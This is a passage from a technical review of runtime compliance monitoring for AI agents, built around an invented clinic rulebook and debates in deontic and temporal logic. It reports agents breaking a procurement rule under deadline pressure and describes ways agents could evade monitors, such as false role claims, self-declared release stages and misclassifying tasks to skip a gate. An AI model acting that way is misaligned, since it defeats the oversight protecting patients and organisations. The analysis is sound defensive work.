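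Across all wordings and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. These averages overstate disobedience because the neutral wording, as the paper quotes it, mentions a regulation without stating what it requires, and another version tells the agent that compliance is not mandatory. An agent that picks the cheap supplier in those conditions may have read the text correctly. The fall from 100% to 34% under the "requires" wording is much stronger evidence of disobedience, because the rule did not change.

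Social signals also had large effects in tests that used the neutral wording. When a manager had authorised the agent to choose any supplier, compliance was zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. With a small fine, news that a peer company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92%. Deadline pressure from the user had the most consistent effect, reducing compliance to 9% or below in all twelve models. Okamoto and colleagues then added an instruction to follow all laws regardless of what the user asks. Under deadline pressure, only Qwen returned to 100%, and GPT-OSS, the next best, reached 45%.

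This is a problem for the argument from vague words. "Urgent" is a standard example of a condition that needs judgment, and claims of urgency were the most reliable way to get these models to set a rule aside. Under the reworded R4, a caller who wanted a record could stress that time was short.

Of 6,743 violations, 96% came with reasoning that mentioned the regulation, so a second model could have used the explanations to help detect violations. A monitor in this experiment would not need the explanations, though, because the supplier list shows who is certified and a one-line formula would catch every violation. The study also tested only agents with a purchase to complete, so it doesn't show whether the same pressure would affect a separate judge.

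### Showing the state, stating the instruction, or enforcing it

Once a system has worked out which rules apply, it can either give the result to the agent as information or enforce it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* compares these options on simulated purchasing projects. Over 44 turns, a user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and mentions finished steps again. The agent must carry out each permitted step exactly once, unless the user orders a repeat. An episode counts as a success only if it contains no errors.

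The study varies how the agent learns the state of the task. It gets only the conversation, an accurate checklist, or a direct instruction such as "already done". In the strongest version, a gate also refuses any step that is blocked, cancelled or already done. These are the success rates for projects with ten steps, with 128 episodes per figure:

| What the agent gets | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning at each turn | Qwen3.6-35B |
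|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Accurate checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Direct instruction | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Instruction and gate | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

In one episode, the agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done and then booked it again. A correct list of rules in the prompt may therefore not be enough, which is a problem for designs that let the agent decide which rules apply. When the agent reasons at each turn, the gap between the instruction and the gate narrows considerably and is no longer statistically significant.

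The gate also combines a model with a formal engine. The model builds the list of steps from the user's brief and matches each request to a step, and software then applies the rules. When another model reworded the requests, matching accuracy fell from 100% to about 97.7%, or roughly one mistake per 44-turn episode. This cut the gate's success rate from 1.00 to 0.78. The rate for direct instructions fell from 0.92 to 0.58 because the agent obeyed instructions that were now wrong. Success rates for the conversation and checklist versions did not change significantly.

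Enforcement hurt performance on PM-Bench, a test where the agent must recognise from free text when to act. The smaller model's success rate was 0.63 with the conversation alone, 0.72 with the checklist, and 0.55 when a gate enforced the matching model's judgment. The gate blocked about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

The clinics could apply this to each rule separately. The scheduling software records the agent's role, so a gate can enforce R1. Deciding whether a hospital's request is urgent requires a judgment about free text, like those in PM-Bench, and a gate that relied on a model's answer would sometimes withhold a record that a patient needs. It would be safer to show the model's answer and the passages that support it to a clinician, who would make the decision.

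### Formal systems also need a reader

Defenders of model-based judging can reply that formal monitors also rest on interpretation. Someone had to decide that R5 accepts a sign-off given before the release stage, and that a click on "approve" counts as a sign-off. Palumbo and colleagues concede much of this about their own system, FORGE. It guarantees that the agent obeys the Datalog policy if it intercepts every relevant action and records the facts accurately, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy matches the original text. A model translating the text may omit a clause, add an unsupported rule or get a condition wrong, and the text itself may be ambiguous.

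The reply is correct, but the two interpretations happen at different times. A drafter interprets R5 once, before any letter goes out, and a lawyer can review the result. Palumbo and colleagues suggest checking that every written requirement has a formal rule and every formal rule has a basis in the text. A model that judges each case interprets R5 every time, possibly under pressure from the person making the request, and nobody can review those interpretations in advance.

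If a rule is interpreted only once, a mistake in the interpretation affects every case. For example, if clinicians click "approve" just to close a window, a formal monitor for R5 will pass every letter they approve unread until someone changes the definition of a sign-off. A model that read the log might detect that one clinician had approved forty letters in a minute.

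## Whether temporal logic can express real obligations

After deciding what a rule means, a drafter still needs a language that can state it. A temporal formula is true of some traces and false of others, and logicians have long disagreed about whether that is enough to express an obligation. Rules that apply only after something has gone wrong are a hard test, such as R3, the duty to report a sending that broke R2.

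### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that such rules cause trouble even in a logic designed for obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example as four sentences:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
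4. Jones doesn't go.

The third sentence is a contrary-to-duty obligation. All four could be true together, and none seems to follow from the others.

Two principles of standard deontic logic, which writes "it ought to be that" as O, matter here. If O(*p* → *q*) and O*p* both hold, then so does O*q*. And O*p* and O¬*p* never hold together. With *g* for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them", the sentences lead to a contradiction:

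```
(1) O g
(2) O (g → t)
(3) ¬g → O ¬t
(4) ¬g

From (1) and (2):  O t
From (3) and (4):  O ¬t
```

A drafter can avoid the contradiction by giving both conditionals the same form, but then one of them is redundant. If the third sentence is O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), it follows from the first, but so does the opposite instruction, O(¬*g* → *t*). If the second sentence is *g* → O*t*, it follows from the fourth, because a conditional with a false condition counts as true.

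The clinics get the same contradiction if they add the sensible rule that an agent that has not broken R2 must not report a breach. After the agent sends the record to the laboratory at 10:00, the logic derives both a duty to report and a duty not to report. Without that rule there is no contradiction, but R2 and R3 still combine into one strange duty not to send the record and to report having sent it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the parallel case of a duty to keep a promise and apologise for breaking it, and calls this the "pragmatic oddity". Allowing duties to conflict doesn't help, because in this family of logics a single conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden.

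One remedy is to let a fact trigger a conditional duty only once the fact is settled, for example because it is in the past. This suits a monitor, which reads only past events. The duty not to report holds until 10:00, when the duty to report replaces it.

Dates don't solve every version of the puzzle. Gupta and colleagues discuss a version in which there ought to be no dogs, there ought to be no warning sign if there are no dogs, there ought to be a sign if there are dogs, and there are dogs. The ban on dogs and the duty to put up a sign apply at the same time. Their program treats each duty as a constraint and drops the constraint when a known fact breaks it, so it correctly requires the sign. But a monitor that worked this way would need a separate record that the dogs still ought not to be there.

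### Governatori's Privacy Act

A temporal monitor avoids Chisholm's contradiction because it represents rules as formulas and facts separately as a trace, so a breach makes a formula false without contradicting anything. If Jones stays at home and tells nobody, the first rule is false on that trace and the other two are true.

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that temporal logic still has trouble with real laws, which contain permissions and remedies as well as duties. The argument uses an invented Privacy Act based on Australian privacy law:

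- **Section 1** forbids the collection of personal information without a court order.
- **Section 2** makes it a defence to destroy illegally collected personal information before accessing it.
- **Section 3** forbids the collection of medical information, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose an organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses collecting the personal information. But the organisation never had permission to collect it, so section 3 prohibited collecting the medical information, and nothing excuses that. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, who all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

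Governatori translates the Act into linear temporal logic using ALWAYS for bans and EVENTUALLY for permissions. EVENTUALLY suits permissions because it means "not always absent", and a permission is the absence of a ban.

Section 2 is harder to translate into temporal logic. The obvious translation starts with the condition "if personal information is never collected, and is collected now", which can't be true. Governatori instead introduces ⊗, an operator for compensating duties based on earlier work with Antonino Rotolo. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some point and ψ holds then or later.

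A compensating duty differs from an ordinary contrary-to-duty obligation in two ways. First, it arises from a violation, whereas the usual formula for a contrary-to-duty obligation mentions only the act, so it would also require an organisation to destroy information it had collected under a court order. Second, fulfilling a compensating duty makes the situation legal again, though less than ideal.

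With *A* for collecting personal information, *B* for destroying it, *C* for a court order and *D* for collecting medical information, the Act becomes:

```
N1.  NOT C IMPLIES (NOT A ⊗ B)
N2.  C IMPLIES EVENTUALLY A
N3.  (ALWAYS NOT A) IMPLIES (ALWAYS NOT D)
N4.  (EVENTUALLY A) IMPLIES (EVENTUALLY D)
```

In the disputed case, *A* and *D* happen first, *B* happens next, and *C* never holds. N1 is true because the destruction follows the collection. N2 is true because there is no court order. N3 is true because *A* happens, which makes its condition false, and N4 is true because *A* and *D* both happen. The trace therefore satisfies all four formulas, although the lawyers considered it illegal. Governatori concludes that linear temporal logic might not be suitable for modelling norms.

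### The reply: describe the acceptable traces

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) argue in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* that the problem lies in the translation, because "obligatory" doesn't mean "always true" and "permitted" doesn't mean "eventually true". Under N2, an organisation with a court order will collect the information, so one that obtained an order and never used it would break the rule. Just as oddly, an organisation that illegally collected only personal information, and then destroyed it, would break N4 by failing to collect medical information too.

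Alechina and colleagues instead write down which traces the Act accepts (the first formula is slightly shortened here):

```
Fully compliant:   ALWAYS (C OR (NOT A AND NOT D))

Weakly compliant:  EVENTUALLY (A AND NOT C)
                   AND ALWAYS (A AND NOT C IMPLIES EVENTUALLY B)
                   AND ALWAYS (NOT C IMPLIES NOT D)

Violating:         EVENTUALLY (NOT C AND
                               (D OR (A AND NOT EVENTUALLY B)))
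```

Every trace falls into exactly one of these classes. The disputed trace is violating, because *D* happens without *C*. Temporal logic can also express the ⊗ operator, since φ ⊗ ψ is equivalent to "ALWAYS φ OR EVENTUALLY (NOT φ AND EVENTUALLY ψ)".

This disproves the claim that temporal logic cannot separate legal from illegal traces under the Act. Governatori had not quite made that claim, and conceded that the paradox shows only that one particular translation fails. Governatori thought someone could always list the lawful traces and work back to formulas that fit them. But this would be useless, Governatori argued, because people would first have to work out which norms hold and when, and because checking a system against formulas derived from its own lawful traces could only give a positive result.

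The second reason doesn't apply to the reply, because the reply's formulas come from the Act and a new trace can violate them. The first reason still applies, because section 3 refers to permission to collect personal information, while the formulas refer only to *C*. A person had to work out that this permission exists exactly when there is a court order. If the legislature amended section 1 to allow collection with the individual's consent, the effect of section 3 would change but its text would stay the same. A drafter would have to find and correct every *C* in all three formulas.

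In a keynote abstract from after the exchange, Governatori still argues that temporal logic either misses some aspects of normative reasoning or gives results that conflict with the expected legal outcome.

### Both methods on R2, R3 and R4

Let *s* stand for sending a region A patient's record outside the group without consent, *e* for being in the care role during a declared emergency, and *r* for a report to the privacy officer. Governatori's translation gives two formulas:

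```
R2 and R3:  NOT e IMPLIES (NOT s ⊗ r)
R4:         e IMPLIES EVENTUALLY s
```

The second formula expresses the emergency permission as a prediction that the agent will send the record. Under this formula, if the hospital had not asked for the record on Monday, the agent would have broken R4 by sending nothing.

The first formula is too lenient in the laboratory case. If the agent reports the sending on Wednesday, the formula is true and the verdict no longer shows a breach. That result is right for the Privacy Act, where destroying the information is a defence, but reporting a breach of R2 doesn't excuse the breach. Governatori accepts that some duties may arise from a violation without compensating for it, and R3 is one of them.

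The same formula is too strict about the hospital, because it checks for an emergency only at the moment of evaluation. If the hospital sending were the only one on Monday, the formula evaluated at 09:00, when there is no emergency, would require a report of the lawful sending two hours later.

The method of Alechina and colleagues, with a time limit added for R3, gives three classes:

```
No breach:          ALWAYS (s IMPLIES e)

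Breach, reported:   EVENTUALLY (s AND NOT e)
                    AND ALWAYS (s AND NOT e
                                IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,72h] r)

Breach, unreported: EVENTUALLY (s AND NOT e
                                AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,72h] r)
```

At 10:00 on Monday, the laboratory sending eliminates the first class. If there is no further breach, the choice between the other two depends on whether the agent reports that sending by 10:00 on Thursday. The hospital sending has no effect. These verdicts are right, although a full version would need variables to match each report to its sending. But R4 is again only an exception inside other formulas, so the verdict does not show that a permission excused the hospital sending.

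### Rules that refer to other rules

Six years before Governatori's paper, Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008), in *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*, extended temporal logic so that a drafter can keep permissions as separate rules. They worked with US regulations for blood banks. One rule requires a hepatitis B test for every donation, except as specified in a second rule, which exempts source plasma. A drafter could merge the two into "test every donation that is not source plasma", but the full version of the first rule has six exceptions, some with qualifications of their own. Merging rules can produce a result exponentially longer than the originals.

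In their logic, each rule has a name, a label (obligation or permission), a condition and a consequence. A condition can include the predicate "by", which tests what follows from another rule. In a simplified notation, R2 and R4 look like this:

```
R2, obligation:  IF region_A(p) AND outside(q) AND no_consent(p, q)
                    AND NOT BY[R4] send(p, q)
                 THEN NOT send(p, q)

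R4, permission:  IF care_role AND emergency
                 THEN send(p, q)
```

When a rule's condition is true, the checker attaches the rule's consequence to that point in the trace as an annotation, whether or not the agent complies. A permission matters only when another rule refers to it. For Monday's sendings, the annotations would be:

| Monday | Annotation | Agent's action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
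| 10:00 | R2: do not send to the laboratory | Sends | Breach |
| 11:05 | R4: may send to the hospital | Sends | No breach |
| After 13:00 | R2: do not send to the hospital | Sends nothing | No breach |

The annotated trace shows which rule applied at each moment, separately from whether the agent obeyed it. This logic can also express section 3 of the Privacy Act. The ban on collecting medical information would apply unless section 1 permitted the collection of personal information. Without a court order there is no such permission, so collecting medical information is a breach even if the organisation later destroys the personal information.

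The logic also partly addresses Governatori's complaint that people have to work out the result themselves. Before checking a trace, the prototype replaces each reference to another rule with that rule's conditions, a step that Alechina and colleagues did by hand. The replacement is correct only if a single instance of the other rule is always enough to settle the reference. Dinesh and colleagues found this was true of the regulations they studied, but no program can determine it for every possible set of rules.

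References can also be circular. For example, if a rule requires something exactly when it doesn't require it, the checker leaves the rule's truth value undetermined.

Dinesh and colleagues tested the prototype on 12 sentences of the regulations (seven obligations and five permissions). Replacing the references took 26 seconds. Checking a stored database state then took 12 seconds for 100 donations and 1,042 seconds for 10,000. They considered this practical for audits of short traces but not yet for live monitoring.

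### Translating temporal logic into SCIFF

SCIFF is a logic-programming framework that produces explicit expectations about events. R3 could be a SCIFF rule that creates an expectation of a report by *T* + 72 hours if the agent sends a record in breach of R2 at time *T*. Other rules can create negative expectations, that an event should not happen. A trace complies if SCIFF can find a consistent set of expectations that satisfies the rules and matches what happened.

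In *Evaluating Compliance* (2018), Chesani, Gavanelli and colleagues prove that a program can translate any formula of linear temporal logic into SCIFF so that exactly the same traces comply. The translation breaks the formula into three kinds of clause, then turns each clause into a SCIFF rule. The clauses state what holds at the start, what must hold at the next step and what must hold eventually. Breaking up the formula introduces extra symbols, so the proof also has to show that the SCIFF rules create expectations only about real events, never about these symbols.

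The proof covers only the translation from linear temporal logic to SCIFF, because SCIFF has variables and arithmetic that linear temporal logic lacks. The translated SCIFF program may also never finish running. Chesani and colleagues propose avoiding this by working with finite traces, which are all that a runtime monitor has.

The two approaches agree on every trace, but this theorem does not settle the dispute in favour of temporal logic. Chesani and colleagues explicitly leave out normative concepts such as obligations, and the translation shows why this matters. To reproduce temporal logic's truth values, the translated program adds an expectation for every event that happens. When the agent opens the clinical notes at 09:35 on Monday, the program contains an expectation that it will open them at 09:35, although no rule requires this. The translation preserves the verdict on the whole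 trace, but its expectations can no longer be read as a list of duties. If a drafter wrote a SCIFF rule directly for R3, the resulting expectation would correspond to the duty to report.

### What the two sides disagree about

Alechina and colleagues ask which traces comply, and temporal logic is adequate to answer that for all the examples above. Many rules for AI agents need nothing more. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) defines five general obligations, each of which requires approval, consent or confirmation before one class of risky action, such as deleting data or transferring money. Temporal logic can also express contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that follow a breach. Neufeld and colleagues used a version of temporal logic for finite traces to train agents on them.

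Governatori also wants the logic to work out which duties and permissions hold, and why. The privacy officer needs this on Tuesday, when R3 is still open and its verdict is undecided. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) describes a policy framework that treats this as a separate task and sorts obligations at a given time into states such as active, fulfilled, violated and expired.

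Temporal logic can express some of this too. The formula "NOT *r* SINCE (*s* AND NOT *e*)" is true from an unlawful sending until the agent reports it, so it can be used to test whether R3 is in force. But a drafter has to write this formula in addition to the one for compliance. If the two don't match, the monitor could require a report that the compliance formula doesn't.

A program could instead generate the formulas from rules that state duties and permissions directly. Solda, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) combine a temporal logic with a deontic one and translate part of the combined language into linear temporal logic, with only polynomial growth in size. If their rules fall within that part, the clinics could keep R4 as a permission in the text they maintain and still run an ordinary temporal monitor.

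## Establishing role, jurisdiction and task stage

Formulas, register entries and defeasible rules all contain terms such as "in the billing role" and "lives in region A". A monitor can't observe a role or a jurisdiction directly, so it relies on records from other software. Somebody has to decide which records establish which facts and which sources to trust.

### Counts-as rules

The philosopher John Searle described the link between a record and its official meaning as a rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, paper with certain European Union symbols counts as money in the EU (King, 2016, *Governing Governance*).

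A rule that gives an observed fact an official meaning must specify the context, because the same act can mean different things in different places. Gómez-Sebastià, Álvarez Napagao and colleagues (2012), in *Towards runtime support for norm change from a monitoring perspective*, write such a rule as [*c*](γ₁ → γ₂), where *c* is the context, γ₁ the observed fact and γ₂ its official meaning. In an example from a talk by Gómez-Sebastià and colleagues, raising a hand counts as a bid at Sotheby's but as leaving at the Osaka fish market.

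The clinics need at least four counts-as rules to determine which of their rules are in force:

| Fact | Record that counts as establishing it | Source of the record | Who could gain from a false record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | An assignment in the schedule | Scheduling software | An agent that needs a file to finish its task |
| Region | The latest address on file | Patient registry | A clinic that wants fewer consent checks |
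| Emergency | A declaration by the duty manager | Emergency log | A caller who wants a record quickly |
| Release stage | A change of status in the letter queue | Workflow software | An agent that would otherwise wait for a signature |

### Trusted observers

In their purchasing example, Modgil and colleagues name two abuses that threaten the supplier and the finance department. "Sanction avoidance" is announcing a payment that was never made, and "sanction imposition" is hiding one that was. The parties can prevent the first by agreeing that only money in the supplier's account counts as payment. Preventing the second requires someone both sides trust, such as the bank, to report the deposit.

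R3 has the same weakness. If the agent's outgoing message counts as the report to the privacy officer, the agent can avoid a breach by writing to a dead address. If only the officer's confirmation counts, the agent is in breach whenever the officer forgets to confirm. A delivery record from the mail server would avoid both problems.

The parties can also agree on what brings a rule into force and what ends it. False reports about these conditions may be harder to notice than false reports about compliance. If a wrong address keeps R2 out of force, for example, the monitor records no breach for anyone to dispute.

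In Modgil and colleagues' design, an observer reports only whether a condition holds, and the monitor interprets the report. The observer can be a person, a bank, a website or a program. The monitor attaches an observer's name to each condition, so one monitor can serve several organisations without confusing their reports. For example, an emergency at another group of clinics would not activate R4 here. This works only if nobody can insert a false observer's name into the trace.

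Observers can have duties of their own, and a second monitor can check that they meet them. Modgil and colleagues suggest that somebody dealing with eBay would trust PayPal's reports more readily if PayPal, which eBay then owned, faced sanctions for misreporting. But the second monitor needs observers too, so eventually the parties have to accept reports that nobody checks.

### Roles, delegation and duties that outlast them

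An agent's own statement about its role is poor evidence, because an agent that needs a file has a reason to claim a role with access to it. The clinics can look up their own agents' roles in the scheduling software. An agent from another organisation would need a credential, which is a signed statement about who it is or what it may do. The clinics would then have to name the issuers they trust, as AgenticRei's policies do.

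Delegation makes it harder to decide whose credential a policy should trust for a particular action. OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standard protocols for logging in and granting access, can establish who an agent is and on whose behalf it acts, but Joshi and colleagues point out that the protocols alone do not determine which credential to trust.

Suppose an agent in the billing role asks a second agent, in the care role, to open a patient's clinical notes and summarise them. The care agent is allowed to open notes, and the billing agent never opens any. A monitor that checks only each agent's own role finds no breach of R1, even though the billing agent has received information from the notes. The clinics could add a rule that opening notes on behalf of an agent in the billing role counts as opening them in that role. The monitor can apply this rule only if the trace records the full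 chain of delegation.

An agent's powers can also grow while its official role stays the same. Joshi and colleagues describe this as a common failure in financial services. Staff gradually relax the confirmation requirements and raise the limits on what the agent may do alone. The agent ends up with high-risk powers under rules written for a cautious pilot project, although nobody decided to promote it. A monitor would not detect this because the agent's official role has not changed. The clinics could require somebody to confirm or change an agent's role after each change to its permissions.

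When an agent changes role, only some of its duties should end. R1 ends when the agent leaves the billing role. If R3 ended with the care role, an agent could escape its reporting duty by switching roles. The separate expiration condition in Modgil and colleagues' model prevents this, as long as only the report can end R3. In their example, a traffic warden's duty arises when a car is parked on a yellow line between 2 and 3 p.m., and it continues after 3 p.m. if the warden hasn't yet dealt with the car.

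The drafter also has to choose whether a rule addresses a role or a particular agent. Gómez-Sebastià and colleagues allow either, but both cause problems for R3. If R3 addresses the agent, the duty follows it into a role where it may be unable to comply. For example, an agent that returns to the billing role on Monday afternoon still owes the privacy officer a report, but R1 stops it from opening the notes that would explain why it sent the record. If R3 addresses the care role, the duty passes to the next agent in that role, which can open the notes but did not make the decision to send the record.

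Language-model agents add another difficulty, because an agent's session may end on Monday night, leaving nobody to report on Thursday. It would be safer to address R3 to the role and name a staff member who takes over the duty when no agent holds that role.

### A region A patient on a region B server

The clinics' agent has one role at a time, but the same act can fall under several jurisdictions. Li, Balke and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting conflicts in legal systems*, argue that people usually need to know whether a particular course of action has a different legal meaning in each of two legal systems, rather than a complete list of the differences between them. A companion paper, *Legal Conflict Detection in Interacting Legal Systems*, describes a program that finds such conflicts when given an event. In one case, EU privacy law and US surveillance law conflict over whether Facebook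 is permitted or obliged to share data.

Courts use conflict-of-law rules to choose which country's law governs a dispute. These rules fit cross-border digital matters poorly, according to *Legal freedom or legal mush*, an analysis from bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation. States therefore often claim jurisdiction over such matters unilaterally, usually because something happened on their territory.

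Suppose the clinics store their records on a server in region B. Region B's law requires anyone who operates a server there to hand over a record within seven days of a request from the region's health authority. At 16:00 on Monday, the authority requests the record of the region A patient, who has not consented. Region A claims jurisdiction over the act because the patient lives there, and region B claims it because the server is there. Each claim is a counts-as rule in that region's law, so the monitor has no neutral rule for choosing between them.

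King provides a formal way to describe such cases. An institution, in this sense a system of rules such as a law or a contract, is a tuple ⟨*E*, *F*, *C*, *G*, *D*, Δ⟩:

- *E* and *F* are the events that can happen and the facts that can hold, including duties.
- *G* contains rules by which one event counts as another.
- *C* contains rules by which an event starts or ends a fact.
- *D* contains rules by which one fact counts as another.
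- Δ is the set of facts that hold at the start.

The institutions form a graph with an arrow from institution *i* to institution *j* if *j* governs *i*. King numbers the institutions so that *i* is always smaller than *j*, which prevents two institutions from governing each other. When *i* creates a duty, the duty also appears as a fact in *j*, whose own counts-as rules can give it a more abstract meaning.

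King's main example is a 2006 EU directive that required member states to make communications companies store data about people's calls and messages. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights governs the directive and requires fair processing of personal data. Under the Charter's counts-as rules, an obligation to store call data is an obligation to store personal data. If the user has not consented, the obligation is also one to process data without consent, which counts as unfair processing. The directive therefore breaches the Charter by creating this duty, even before any company has stored data.

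For the patient's record, assume that both regions have signed a treaty against laws that force disclosure without consent. Let obl(*x*, *d*) mean that *x* must happen by *d*, and let pro(*x*, never) be a ban with no end date:

```
Region A:  IF no_consent      THEN pro(disclose, never)
Region B:  IF authority_asks  THEN obl(disclose, 7 days)
Treaty:    IF no_consent      THEN obl(disclose, 7 days)
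                                   COUNTS AS forced_disclosure
           pro(forced_disclosure, never)
```

The verdicts then depend on what the agent and the patient do:

| What happens | Region A's ban | Region B's duty | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority asks for the record | Undecided | Undecided | Region B in breach |
| The agent sends it without consent | Violated | Satisfied | Region B in breach |
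| The agent withholds it for seven days | Undecided | Violated | Region B in breach |
| The patient consents in time and the agent sends it | No breach | Satisfied | No further breach |

The treaty verdict concerns region B's lawmakers and does not release the agent from the duty to disclose. Only a court ruling or an amendment could release it, and either can take years. The European Court of Justice annulled the data retention directive in 2014, eight years after the EU issued it.

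A higher authority can rank conflicting rules when they belong to one hierarchy. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an organisation that bans data exports, a project that permits one, and a regulatory override for a subpoena. But nobody at the clinics has the authority to rank region A's law against region B's. Leaving the two rules unranked in a defeasible logic would be worse, because each would stop the other from applying.

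The monitor should instead keep a separate verdict for each region and alert a person when the request arrives, while there are still seven days to ask the patient for consent. The clinics could also avoid this conflict by storing region A records in region A.

### Who declares a release

R5 requires a clinician's signature on a letter at the release stage. Its formula requires no signature at earlier stages, so whoever declares the stage controls whether the signature is required. If the agent declares the stage, it can post an unsigned letter before declaring the release, or never declare it.

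King's model uses "empowerment" to limit whose declarations take effect. An event has an official effect only while the institution empowers it to. King describes an auction system in which announcing that the auction is open counts as opening it, because the speaker has the role of auctioneer. The clinics could likewise recognize a declaration of release only if it comes from the workflow software or a clinician. A declaration from anyone else would appear in the trace but have no official effect.

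Empowerment prevents false declarations but not missing ones. If nobody declares the release, the agent can still post the letter unsigned. To close this gap, posting the letter has to count as releasing it.

In *Compliant AI Infrastructure for Regulated Finance*, Kurz and Magg (2025) propose a similar test for AI agents at financial institutions in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Their system classifies an output as "internal" if it stays within the institution and "external" if it goes to a client, an authority or the market. It treats a workflow with both kinds of output as external. A gate then blocks any external output that breaks an active ban or lacks a required document, such as proof of an identity check. Under this test, a letter from the clinics to any outside address would count as a release, whatever its status in the queue.

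An internal document can later become external, for example when somebody pastes a summary into a client letter. Kurz and Magg acknowledge that such reuse requires a new check. A monitor would have to follow the text from one document to the next, which is much harder than reading a status field.

Treating the posting as the release also means the agent learns that it needs a signature only when the monitor holds the letter. The clinics could use the official declaration to tell the agent about R5 in advance and use the letter's destination to decide whether to hold it.

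### When the rulebook changes

The monitor also has to know which version of the rules applies. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for many of its duties for high-risk AI systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A monitor still using the original text would have wrongly treated some of these duties as binding from 2 August 2026.

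King handles such changes with two timelines, one for events and one for versions of the rules. The state *S*ᵥ:ₜ contains the facts and duties at time *t* according to version *v*. For example, the state for 1 September 2026 under the original AI Act (version 1) contains high-risk duties that the state under the amended Act (version 2) does not.

An auditor may need version 2 to determine whether a company was in breach that September, and version 1 to understand why the company had spent the spring preparing for duties that did not take effect.

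Kurz and Magg attach a jurisdiction, an article, a version and an effective interval to every legal clause in their system. When an agent is about to act, a compiler selects the clauses in effect at that moment and turns them into checks. The same inputs under the same version always produce the same checks, so an auditor can replay the decision. The system also discards clauses from outside the task's jurisdiction. For the record on the region B server, that jurisdiction would have to include both regions, or the system would discard one region's conflicting clauses.

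Effective dates do not determine what happens to duties that are already open. Gómez-Sebastià and colleagues take four operations from legal theory, two for adding a rule and two for removing one:

| Operation | Acts after the change | Acts before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective promulgation | The new rule applies | They can activate the rule but not violate it |
| Retroactive promulgation | The new rule applies | They can activate the rule and violate it |
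| Abrogation | The old rule no longer applies | Open duties and unrepaired violations remain |
| Annulment | The old rule no longer applies | The monitor deletes all duties and violations under the rule |

If region A abrogates R3 on Tuesday, the agent still has until Thursday to report Monday's sending. If the region annuls R3 instead, the duty to report disappears. Annulment can also require officials to undo what they have already done. Gómez-Sebastià and colleagues give the examples of releasing a prisoner and returning a fine.

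Prospective rules take past events into account because many facts remain true after the events that established them. For example, a new rule for people born in Spain applies to somebody born there before the rule existed. To find such cases, the monitor starts a second monitor for the new rule and runs the whole log of past events through it. The original monitor then copies the duties that these events activated. For a retroactive rule, it also copies the violations, fulfilments and repairs.

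As with a changed formula, the replay works only if the clinics have kept the log. Gómez-Sebastià and colleagues left tests of the replay's efficiency to future work.

Abrogating a rule rather than annulling it can have odd results, as the paper shows with a simplified version of Spain's smoking law. A 2005 law required bars larger than 100 square metres to provide a separate smoking area, and an amendment in 2011 banned such areas. If lawmakers abrogate the first rule, a large bar that never built a smoking area is still in violation and has to build one. The new area then violates the second rule, so the bar has to remove it. Annulling the first rule would avoid this.

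The AI Act's postponement avoided this problem for the duties due in August 2026 because they had not yet started to apply. If the amendment had come a week later, lawmakers would have had to decide how to treat duties already in force.

A monitor also needs to track who may change the rules. King, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, treats the power to amend as another counts-as rule, under which a parliament's vote counts as a change in the law. Such a rule can have conditions. In one of King's examples, a retroactive change is valid only if it does not make a criminal of anyone who was not one under the previous version.

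A lawmaker with the power to amend past rules could use it to delete that power from the beginning, which would make the amendment invalid. King's model leaves out amendments that undermine themselves like this and applies as many of the others as it can.

In the clinics, an edit to the monitor's rule file should count as a rule change only if an authorised person has signed it, because some agents can rewrite their own policies. Kurz and Magg require such a sign-off for every policy version they store.

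### At start-up or at each call

The simplest monitor would read the role, region, emergency status and task stage once, when the agent starts work. Here is how it would judge Monday's events, with an unsigned letter added at 15:30:

| Monday | Context read once, at 09:00 | Context read at each call |
|---|---|---|
| 09:35. Opens clinical notes | Breach of R1 | No breach |
| 10:00. Sends record to laboratory | Breach of R2 | Breach of R2 |
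| 11:05. Sends record to hospital | Breach of R2 and a new duty under R3 | No breach |
| 15:30. Posts an unsigned letter | No breach | Breach of R5 |

A monitor that reads the context only once raises two false alarms and misses a breach. Joshi and colleagues report that a joint advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US signals intelligence agency NSA, and their foreign partners recommends evaluating policy at each call rather than at start-up.

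Checking the rules at every call is fast, and AgenticRei needs less than 10 milliseconds. Looking up the facts may take longer, and each lookup depends on another system that can be slow or out of service. The monitor doesn't have to look up every fact at every call. It can store the patient's region and update it when the registry reports a move, but it should read the emergency log whenever the agent tries to send a record.

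Kurz and Magg place the first check at the level of the task. The agent determines whether any of the listed legal provisions applies to a task τ, written as χ(τ) = 1 if one does and χ(τ) = 0 if none does. In their pseudocode, a task with χ(τ) = 0 goes ahead as internal work without further legal checks, so an agent that wrongly answers 0 also bypasses the gate. An auditor can recompute χ(τ) from the stored record and find the mistake, but by then a client may already have received the output.

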